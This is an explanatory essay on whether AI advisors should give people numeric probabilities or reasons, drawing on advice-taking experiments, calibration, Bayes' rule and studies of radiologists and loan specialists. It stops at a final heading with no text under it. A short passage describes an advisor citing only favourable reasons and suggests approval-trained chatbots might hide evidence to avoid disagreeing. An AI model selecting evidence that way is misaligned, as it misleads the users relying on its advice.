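# Should AI advisors give people numeric probabilities or reasons?

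## What can an advisor give, and how is the use of advice measured?

An AI advisor is a computer system that people consult before making their own judgment or decision. Most are now chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. An advisor can state how probable something is, give the evidence and arguments about it (its *reasons*), or do both. The format may affect how far people follow the advice, and whether they follow it when they should.

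Suppose a factory buyer asks an AI advisor whether a supplier will deliver an order of parts by 1 March. Late parts would cost the factory $10,000 in stopped production. The buyer can prevent that loss by ordering a reserve batch elsewhere for $4,000, which is worth doing if the chance of a late delivery is above 40%, meaning the chance of an on-time delivery is below 60%. The advisor could reply in any of five formats.

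| Format | The advisor's reply |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Yes, the parts will arrive by 1 March. |
| Verbal probability | The parts are likely to arrive by 1 March. |
| Percentage | There is a 70% chance that the parts will arrive by 1 March. |
| Reasons without a verdict | The supplier has the parts in stock and confirmed the date in writing last week. Against that, the parts must cross a border where customs checks have been slow since January. |
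| Base rate with adjustments | The supplier delivered 12 of its last 20 orders on time, which is 60%. Having the parts in stock adds about 15 points and the slow customs checks take off about 5, so the chance is about 70%. |

All five replies could rest on the same evidence, but the buyer can do different things with each. "Yes" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance, and the buyer needs to know whether the chance is above or below 60%. "Likely" is not much better. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI's) rules for US intelligence analysts, defines it as 55% to 80%, a range that includes the buyer's cut-off. If the buyer believes the percentage, it is enough to decide on, but it comes with nothing to check. The buyer can check reasons (perhaps they know that the customs queue cleared yesterday), but must then estimate the chance unaided.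 The last format starts from a *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases, and shows each adjustment to it. Adding and subtracting points, as in the table, is a shortcut for the proper arithmetic.

### Two meanings of "70%"

The 70% in the table is an *event probability*, the advisor's stated chance that something will happen. AI systems can also state an *answer confidence*, the chance that the answer they have just given is correct. The two are easy to confuse because they are equal when the answer is "yes, on time", which is correct exactly when the parts arrive on time. But if the screen shows "Late. Confidence: 70%", the chance of an on-time delivery is 30%. A buyer who misreads the 70% as the chance that the parts will arrive on time skips the reserve batch when it is worth buying.

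Suppose a buyer asks what delivery date a contract sets, and the advisor answers "1 March" with 70% confidence. The 70% is the advisor's confidence that the contract says 1 March, not the probability that the supplier will deliver by then.

With more than two possible outcomes, even the best answer may have a low chance of being right. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, giving separate chances of a home win, a draw and an away win for each match. If those chances are 45%, 30% and 25%, "home win" is the best single answer but is still more likely to be wrong than right. The models also rated their overall confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers treat this rating as a general self-assessment, not as the chance that the chosen outcome is correct, but a reader who isn't told this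 could easily mistake it for a probability.

Intelligence analysts state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Their confidence depends on such things as the quality and quantity of their sources. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A National Intelligence University paper reports that senior readers' questions had shown confusion over assessments that combined the two. A chatbot can easily produce the phrase "likely, with high confidence", which could cause the same confusion.

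### The judge-advisor experiment

To measure the effect of advice, researchers need to know what people thought before they received it. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced a design that records this. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that the field needed such a design because most research on group decisions dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered someone who asks for advice and then decides alone.

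In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant, the "judge", first makes an estimate. The judge then receives an advisor's estimate, which may come from another participant, the records of an earlier experiment or a computer. Finally, the judge gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a typical case, in which students estimated the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls.

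The same design works for AI advisors with few changes. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the explanation. After that they predicted again.

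When the estimates are numbers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the buyer first estimates a 40% chance of on-time delivery, then hears the advisor's estimate of 70% and settles on 52%. The buyer moved 12 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is 12/30 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between the two estimates.

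The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero, and it is unreliable when the two are close. A buyer who starts at 68%, hears 70% and ends at 72% has moved past the advice and gets a weight of 2. One who starts at 40%, hears 70% and drops to 34% moves away from the advice and gets −0.2. Such cases are rare, perhaps under 5% according to Løhre and Halkjelsvik, but researchers have to decide how to handle them, and their choice can change the result.

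In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts with advice from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. One analysis dropped the rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast and limited the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. A regression that pooled the rounds, and so gave more influence to those with a large gap between the advice and the first forecast, produced weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55 respectively. The enterprise AI ranks last on the first measure and first on the second, but the margins of error on the regression figures are too wide to rely on either ranking. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) argues for replacing the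 ratio with regression weights.

Average weights can also obscure how individuals used the advice. Individual weights often cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1, so an average of 0.4 could come from six buyers who ignored the advice and four who adopted it fully. Even a weight of 0 does not prove that the advice had no effect. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that advice close to a person's first estimate often left the estimate unchanged but made the person more confident in it.

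Giving advice a high weight is good only if the advice is good. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for a simple case in which the judge and advisor make independent errors that scatter around the true value. The best weight on the advice is the judge's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's error variances. This weight is 0.75 if the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, and 0.5 if the two are equally accurate.

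A person who gives such a superior advisor a weight of 0.4 therefore shows *egocentric discounting*, which means giving one's own estimate more weight than its accuracy justifies. A weight of 0.4 would be far too much for an advisor that guesses. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, describes an experiment in which participants received advice labelled as the output of a random number generator. They should have given it no weight, but they gave it about as much as they gave advice from people who were not labelled as highly expert.

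The formula also works only when the advice is a number, so it can't be applied to a reply that gives only reasons or a bare "yes". To compare percentages with reasons, researchers have to measure how accurate people's beliefs and choices are after they read the reply.

### Scoring a probability

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the things an advisor gives a 70% chance should happen. If an advisor gives a 70% chance that parts will arrive on time, one late delivery doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it becomes suspect if the parts come late in most of the cases that got 70%. An advisor can be well calibrated without being very useful if it just quotes the supplier's overall record for every order. It also needs *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. For delivery forecasts, that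 means giving higher chances to the orders that arrive on time than to those that arrive late.

The *Brier score* is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the parts arrive on time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not. Lower scores are better, and an advisor that gives 50% every time scores 0.25. Here are three invented advisors that forecast the same 20 orders, of which 14 arrived on time.

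| Advisor | Orders 1–10 (9 on time) | Orders 11–20 (5 on time) | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% each | 70% each | Perfect | None | 0.21 |
| B | 90% each | 50% each | Perfect | Some | 0.17 |
| C | 100% each | 10% each | Poor | Same as B | 0.255 |

Advisor C sorts the orders exactly as B does, but its exaggerated probabilities make it perform slightly worse than an advisor that always gives 50%.

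Counting correct predictions does not reveal overconfidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, for which Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both predict that it will happen, so both are right 60% of the time. But their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold.

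The score also works for the person who takes the advice. The buyer's move from 40% to 52% improves the buyer's score from 0.36 to 0.23 if the parts arrive on time, and worsens it from 0.16 to 0.27 if they arrive late. One order is weak evidence, but comparing the buyer's average scores before and after advice over many orders shows whether the advice helped, whatever its format.

### Following advice and rejecting it

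Many experiments with AI ask people for a choice instead of a number. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". Like the weight of advice, this measure doesn't account for whether the AI was right. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. For example, a buyer worried about delay over-relies by dropping a justified worry after a mistaken "yes", and under-relies by keeping an unjustified worry after a correct "yes".

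Even these counts can overstate how well people use advice. If the buyer already expected the parts on time and the AI agrees, a correct final answer doesn't show how the buyer handles advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used measures that avoid this problem by including only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

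*Error recovery* is stricter again. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) define it as the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects in favor of the right one. Rejecting the wrong answer is enough on a yes-or-no question, but on a puzzle with several options, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another. In two of their experiments, each participant got ten questions, and the AI was right on six. Someone who always copied the AI would score 60%, agree with every correct AI answer and have an error recovery of zero, so it makes sense to report agreement and recovery together.

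*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between people's general readiness to take advice and their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. It analyses over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on topics from skin cancer to fake news. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time and switched to the AI's about 20% of the time. A more persuasive format might raise both rates of switching equally, say to 60% and 46%. Accuracy could still rise, because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but people would give up correct answers more often when it was wrong. A format that helps people judge the advice would widen the gap between the two rates.

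Studies of advice need to observe what people do, because how much people say they trust an advisor may not match how much they rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback rated unhelpful assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive, but their reliance did not vary with the assistant's quality.

Weighing advice properly, then, means moving more for better advice than for worse, and ending with more accurate beliefs and better decisions. Beliefs can become more accurate without the decision improving. If 70% is the right figure, the buyer who moved from 40% to 52% is closer to the truth but still below the 60% cut-off, and so still pays $4,000 for a reserve against an expected loss of $3,000. With a weight of 0.7, the buyer would have reached 61% and not bought the reserve. If the advisor had been guessing,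 the buyer would have had no good reason to move toward the advice.

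## What should a rational listener do with a number, and what do reasons add?

The best weight for an advisor's estimate, worked out above for independent errors, always gives an answer between the two estimates, but with probabilities the right answer can be higher or lower than both. If two people have each found good but different evidence that the parts will arrive on time, together they should be more confident than either was alone.

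### Bayes' rule and shared evidence

*Bayes' rule*, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. A 50% chance is odds of 1, 75% is odds of 3 and 90% is odds of 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier will deliver on time, then reads a favorable report of a kind that appears three times as often before on-time deliveries as before late ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, which multiplies the odds from 1 to 3, so the buyer should now believe there is a 75% chance of on-time delivery.

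Suppose the AI advisor also started at 50% and now gives 75%. If it used separate evidence, the buyer should multiply the odds by 3 again, which gives 3 × 3 = 9, or 90%, and the advisor should move to 90% too. (This assumes the evidence is independent given the outcome, meaning that among on-time deliveries, and also among late ones, one piece doesn't help predict the other.) But if the advisor used the same report as the buyer, its 75% adds no new information and both should stay at 75%. The buyer can't tell from the number alone which case applies.

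Suppose each report is a plain yes or no that is right three times in four. A buyer who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should then settle on about 81%, slightly below the midpoint of 82.5%. Two people are more likely to agree if they read the same report than if they read different ones, so their agreement is some evidence that they read the same one.

If the buyer knows what evidence the two sides share, they can count it once by multiplying the two sides' odds and dividing by the odds based on the shared evidence alone. Suppose both sides start at 60% (odds of 1.5) based on the supplier's record, and each reaches 70% (odds of 2.33) on separate further evidence. The combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 / 1.5 = 3.6, or 78%. Without the division, the buyer would count the supplier's record twice and get 84%.

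So a number is enough for a buyer who knows how their evidence overlaps with the advisor's. It is also enough for a buyer who knows nothing that a well-calibrated advisor hasn't already taken into account. That buyer should adopt the advisor's figure, which means a weight of advice of 1. Chatbot users often meet neither condition, because they know things about their situation that they haven't typed in and have little idea what the model learned in training.

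The listener may not know how good the advisor is either. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who knows how their own forecasts and the AI's vary together, but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person can find a rule for using the AI that is sure to reduce their average error. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, such a rule exists only when the AI is good enough, and the person bad enough, to make up for it. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Prompts such as telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

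### Can people reach the right answer by exchanging numbers?

A famous argument suggests that numbers can do more than the shared-evidence problem implies. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. A *prior* is the probability a person gives before seeing any evidence. *Common knowledge* means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The economists Cowen and Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

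The proof starts with all the situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for an event is 70%, she must give 70% in each of those situations, whatever she has observed. The probability of the event across all of them together is therefore also 70%. The same argument applies to Bob's figure. Since Ann and Bob share a prior, both figures equal the probability of the same event over the same situations, so they can't differ.

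The theorem needs strong assumptions. The two people must share a prior, reason without error, and know each other's information structure, meaning what the other could have observed but not necessarily what they did observe. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic biases.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two such people could come to agree by taking turns stating a probability, each treating the other's figure as a clue to what the other has seen. If the number of possible observations is finite, they agree after a finite number of rounds, though they may repeat the same conflicting figures many times first. But the figure they agree on may differ from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

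For example, suppose a shipment will go through one of two ports, and a strike will close one of them. All four combinations of port used and port closed are equally likely. The buyer knows which port the shipment will use, and the advisor knows which port will close. Each would put the chance of an on-time delivery at 50% whichever port they had learned about, so neither learns anything from the other's number, however often they repeat it. If the advisor names the port that will close, the buyer knows for certain whether the shipment will arrive on time.

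Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases "rare". An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains why with an example in which two people each roll a die in private and then state the probability that the rolls match. With fair dice, both say one in six whatever they rolled. With slightly unfair dice, whose faces have chances from 16.4% to 17.0%, each roll leads to a different figure, so a listener who knows the dice can work out the roll from the number. The listener has to be able to decode the figure, which the reviewer expects to fail at ("So your credence is now 70%, which implies … umm … I got nothing"). The advisor also has to state probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point, because in whole percentages nearly all the figures become 17% and the listener usually can't identify the roll.

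Two people can agree on a probability and still have more to learn from each other. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs an example in which two perfectly rational people each say 25% twice, and then both move to 75%. Each time one of them repeats 25%, the other can rule out some of what the speaker might have seen.

A probability also leaves out how much evidence is behind it, as Aumann illustrated with a coin whose bias is unknown. If every bias is equally likely at the outset, the chance that the next toss is heads is two-thirds after a single head. It is also two-thirds after three heads and a tail. Suppose a listener has seen one tail and an advisor says "two-thirds". If the advisor saw a single head, the combined evidence is one head and one tail, and the answer is 50%. If the advisor saw three heads and a tail, it is three heads and two tails, and the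 answer is 57%. (Multiplying the odds would give 50% both times. That shortcut fails here because every toss is evidence about the coin's bias, so the tosses are not independent given the result of the next one.)

### What reasons add, and what they cost

An advisor that gives reasons can name the port or report the tosses. Reasons also let the listener correct a number. In the delivery example, the advisor reached 70% by starting from the supplier's record of 60%, or odds of 1.5. Having the parts in stock doubled the odds to 3, or 75%. The slow customs checks multiplied the odds by about 0.78, lowering them to 2.33, or 70%.

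Suppose the buyer knows that the supplier has just sold that stock to someone else. Without the doubling, the chance is at most 54%, and the reserve batch is worth buying. A buyer who heard only "70%" wouldn't know that the figure depended on a false premise. If the customs queue clears next week, the buyer can remove that factor and return to 75% without asking the advisor again. A buyer who has already allowed for the supplier's record can see that the advisor did too, and avoid counting it twice. The buyer can also use the news about customs, unlike the 70%, to judge other orders that cross the same border.

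Reasons take time to read and skill to use. The buyer has to judge how much each one counts, and the reasons may overlap. For example, "in stock" and "confirmed in writing" add up to weaker evidence if both come from the same salesperson.

Reasons also expose the buyer to an advisor that picks only the ones that suit it. Suppose there are six independent pieces of evidence, three that each double the odds of an on-time delivery and three that each halve them. If the chance starts at 50%, all six together leave it there. An advisor that mentions only the three favorable ones can bring a trusting buyer to odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, without saying anything false. A wary buyer would wonder why there was no bad news but would have to guess what was missing. An advisor can inflate a number too, but a record of past forecasts would expose that habit, while each selected reason would pass a fact-check.

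An advisor may select evidence just to avoid open disagreement. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models an informed sender who dislikes being seen to disagree with the listener. The sender reveals only part of the evidence, and that part tends to confirm the starting view of whichever of the two is more confident. A chatbot trained to win users' approval might do something similar.

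### Why a calibrated number can still lead to bad decisions

Few people multiply odds. A more natural habit is to become more willing to act as either one's own confidence or the AI's rises. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) treats this habit as a minimum condition of rationality, but proves that it can rule out the best decisions even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

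The table below adds delivery figures to one of their examples. The buyer has low, medium or high confidence before hearing the AI's probability. Six combinations of the buyer's confidence and the AI's probability occur, all equally often, and each cell gives the share of orders in that combination that arrive on time.

| Buyer's own confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
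| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated. For example, of the orders it gives a 40% chance of arriving on time, (20 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 40% do. The buyer's confidence is also informative, since the on-time share rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as confidence increases. But when the AI gives a 50% chance, the buyer should skip the reserve batch if their confidence is medium and buy it if their confidence is high. A buyer who relies more on the delivery as their confidence rises can't do both. If a reserve batch costs $4,000 and a late delivery costs $10,000, such a buyer's average cost is at least $3,667 per order, compared with $3,000 under the best possible rule.

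The example is contrived, but a single reversal like that in the middle column is enough to cause the problem. Such a reversal can happen because the buyer's confidence depends partly on things the AI doesn't know. The AI's 50% is then correct on average across buyers but wrong for buyers at each level of confidence.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence *human-aligned* if the event never becomes less likely as the AI's confidence and the person's confidence rise. With perfect alignment, a person can follow the natural habit and still use the best rule. Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for people with low, medium and high confidence, but the AI must then know the person's own view before it gives a number. In the middle column, the AI would say 80% to the buyer with medium confidence and 20% to the buyer with high confidence. Reasons might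 also help, because a buyer who sees what the AI's 50% is based on can judge whether it already includes what they know.

It is less clear how much alignment matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyzed existing data on four tasks. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone on only one, recognizing US cities in photographs, which also had the best alignment. Since the tasks differed in other ways too, the researchers then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile, guessed the color of a card drawn from it, and could revise their guess after seeing the AI's probability that the card was red.

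The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was the worse bet, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better one. But the designer of an AI advisor usually can't change what its users have seen. When the researchers kept the worst-aligned group's cards and adjusted the AI's numbers instead, people's final guesses improved by only about 2 points.

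### When a plain yes or no works better

If listeners handle probabilities badly, they may decide better with less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, model an advisor who wants the same outcome as the listener and chooses how much of an AI's score to reveal. The exact score is best for a listener who follows Bayes' rule. If the listener updates with a bias, it is best to reveal only whether the score is above a well-chosen threshold, provided the advisor knows the listener's private impression of the case.

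Suppose a buyer distrusts AI and will skip the reserve batch only if the advisor's figure is at least 75%, although 60% would be enough. If the advisor says 65% or 70%, this buyer pays for a reserve batch that isn't worth its price. If the advisor says only "yes, above 60%", the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If the average in that range is 80%, the buyer will trust the delivery and skip the reserve batch, which is the right decision for every figure in the range.

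An advisor rarely knows the listener's private impression. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that when the advisor doesn't, the best threshold is often close to the point at which someone who had only the AI's score would change their decision. They tested this with 149 loan specialists, who judged real loan applications with and without an AI's help. The specialists earned the same bonus for correct approvals and correct denials, so the predicted best threshold was 50%.

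| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% threshold than with the full probability. The other two thresholds brought no such gain in accuracy. That is a problem for a general-purpose advisor, because chatbot users have different stakes, whereas a lender can set one threshold for all its staff. The buyer could use a percentage with either the current 60% cut-off or the 90% cut-off that would apply if the reserve batch cost $1,000 instead of $4,000.

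A yes or no also leaves people to guess how strong the advice is. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), participants saw only an AI's judgment of whether the person in a photograph was more likely over or under 21. They changed their beliefs most when they had been almost sure of the opposite. If they had treated the advice as having a fixed likelihood ratio, their probabilities would have changed least in those cases.

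The loan specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked. Following its score would have been right 82% of the time, so their judgment made the results worse. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people judging whether statements were true or false, a task where they did add something. They measured how often people were right at each probability the AI might show them. The curve bent upward toward both ends, so people did better on average with two exact figures than with one message that blended them. The exact probability was therefore the best format when people had to make every decision themselves, though a three-level signal like a traffic light did about as well.

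These participants gave the AI too little weight, so a listener's bias alone isn't enough to make a coarse recommendation better. The two experiments may disagree because of what people know that the AI doesn't. But they don't settle the question, because one used loan professionals and the other used members of the public recruited online.

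## Do people give an advisor's number too little weight or too much?

In most experiments, people who hear an advisor's estimate move less than halfway toward it. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023), Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the advisor's (a "weight of advice" of 0.39). At that weight, a buyer who expects a delivery to take 20 days and hears an advisor say 30 would settle on about 24.

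Researchers often compare the weight people give an advisor's number with 0.5, the best weight if the person's own estimate and the advisor's are independent and equally accurate. On average, people give the advice less weight than that, a pattern called egocentric discounting. The published average may understate this discounting. Statistical checks suggest that some studies with low weights went unpublished, and researchers tend to record a move away from the advice as zero rather than as a negative weight, which raises the average.

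People gave advice more weight when the advisor's description suggested higher quality. They moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The chance of an on-time delivery is more like a stock forecast, so people may give an event probability more weight than the overall average suggests.

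The average of 0.39 also hides differences between people. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analyzed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a two-step model. People first decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then choose how far to move. Compromise was the most common choice overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Suppose 30% of people decline, 10% adopt and 60% compromise with a weight of 0.48. The average is then 0.39, but the people who used the advice moved about halfway or further, so the shortfall would come mostly from those who declined it.

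### Why people discount advice

One explanation for why people give advice too little weight, associated with Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), is that they can see their own reasons but not the advisor's. The buyer who expects 20 days remembers the last three orders and a phone call with the supplier, but sees no reasons for the advisor's estimate of 30. People also take more advice when they know little about the question or find it hard, which fits this explanation. But someone who weighed advice perfectly would do that too, so the finding doesn't show that the explanation is right.

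Yaniv and Kleinberger also suggested that people fear bad advice more than they value good advice. They would then treat an unknown advisor much like a poor one, which fits the small gap between 32% and 37%. Other researchers suggest that people discount advice because they want to decide for themselves and to think well of their own judgment. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, an advisor that gives its reasons should get more weight, but reasons may not help much if people are protecting their self-image.

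The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. Yaniv (2004) asked people for the dates of historical events and found that they gave more distant advice less weight. But Yaniv sorted the advice into three bands (near, intermediate and far), which could hide a more complicated pattern. Schultze and colleagues measured distance continuously in six experiments and found that people gave less weight to advice that was either very far from or very near their first estimate. Except when the advice was very near, people changed their estimates by more days or kilometers as the distance grew, but moved a smaller share of the way toward the advice.

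People have some reason to discount a number that is far from their own estimate, because a bad advisor is more likely to give one. But someone whose own estimate is badly wrong will also find a good advisor's number far from it, and that person has the most to gain from the advice.

### Anchoring on useless numbers

People also move toward numbers that deserve no weight at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed this with a wheel marked from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate it. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45% (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). As far as the participants knew, the wheel was random, so its number told them nothing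 about the answer. Moving toward a number more than the information in it justifies is called *anchoring*.

The two wheel numbers were 55 points apart and people's estimates were 20 points apart, so the wheel shifted the estimates by about 36% of the gap between its numbers. That is close to the 37% weight people gave advisors with a neutral description. The comparison is rough, since the people who saw the wheel hadn't made an estimate beforehand. But it raises the possibility that people move toward advice partly because it is a number, whatever they think of the advisor.

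In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) gave people advice that was introduced as useless, and people still moved toward it. Some participants might have used the advice on purpose, but the effect remained when the analysis allowed for this. The effect also did not depend on the quality of the advice. This agrees with the earlier example of advice from a random number generator.

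### Too little for good advice and too much for bad

The two findings are compatible if the weight people give to advice varies too little with its quality. Any number would influence people somewhat, and trust in the advisor would increase that influence, but not by enough. People would then give good advice too little weight and bad advice too much.

The formula given earlier for the best weight shows how much accuracy people would lose with such a flat response. Suppose a buyer's estimates of delivery times have a typical error of 3 days, where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The table compares three invented advisors whose errors are independent of the buyer's. The buyer gives them the average weights from the meta-analysis for high, neutral and low quality.

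| Advisor's typical error | Best weight | Buyer's error at the best weight | Weight the buyer gives | Buyer's error at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.90 | 0.9 days | 0.48 | 1.6 days |
| 3 days | 0.50 | 2.1 days | 0.37 | 2.2 days |
| 9 days | 0.10 | 2.8 days | 0.32 | 3.5 days |

Egocentric discounting barely hurts a buyer whose advisor is only as accurate as they are. With the most accurate advisor, the buyer does far worse than they could, but still much better than they would alone. With the least accurate advisor, the buyer would do better to ignore the advice.

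The evidence from the meta-analysis fits this account but can't confirm it. The weights of 32%, 37% and 48% are for advisors grouped by how they were described, and a "novice" in one experiment may have been nearly as accurate as an "expert" in another. If the advisors described as poor were only slightly worse than the participants, a weight of 32% would be about right. The experiments with useless advice are stronger evidence about bad advisors, because the best weight on useless advice is zero. For good advisors, the clearest cases come from AI advisors known to be more accurate than the people they advise.

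### Radiologists and AI probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. For some cases, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities that the patient had various conditions, or both. They gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

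The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their average performance, even though their own probabilities shifted toward the AI's. Seeing the AI's probabilities helped the radiologists when the AI was confident but made them less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped when the radiologists themselves were unsure and hurt when they were confident. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve their assessments. So the radiologists had something to add to the AI's judgment, but they combined it badly with their own.

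The researchers compared the radiologists' probabilities with those Bayes' rule would have given. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Giving an advisor too little weight can partly offset the error of counting shared evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each move from 50% to 75% because of the same shadow on an X-ray. The radiologist should stay at about 75%, because the AI's estimate adds little new evidence. Treating the two estimates as independent gives 90%. If the radiologist also underweights the AI, say by multiplying the odds by the square root of 3 instead of 3, the result is 84%. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more, without mentioning the shared evidence, would raise the estimate from 84% to 90%, further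 from the right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI advice still helps when people's only error is underweighting it. In the simplest case, a person who gives the AI's new evidence too little weight ends up between their original view and the correct one. They may keep a decision they should change, but they will never change one they should keep. Double counting can cause that second mistake. If the radiologist in the example recommends follow-up only above 80%, double counting the AI's redundant 75% leads them to recommend follow-up that the evidence doesn't support.

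The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) generalizes the problem by modeling a worker who may trust an AI too much or too little and may overlook that some of their evidence is the same. In the model, whether the AI improves or impairs the worker's judgment depends on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the worker's.

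### A verdict without a probability

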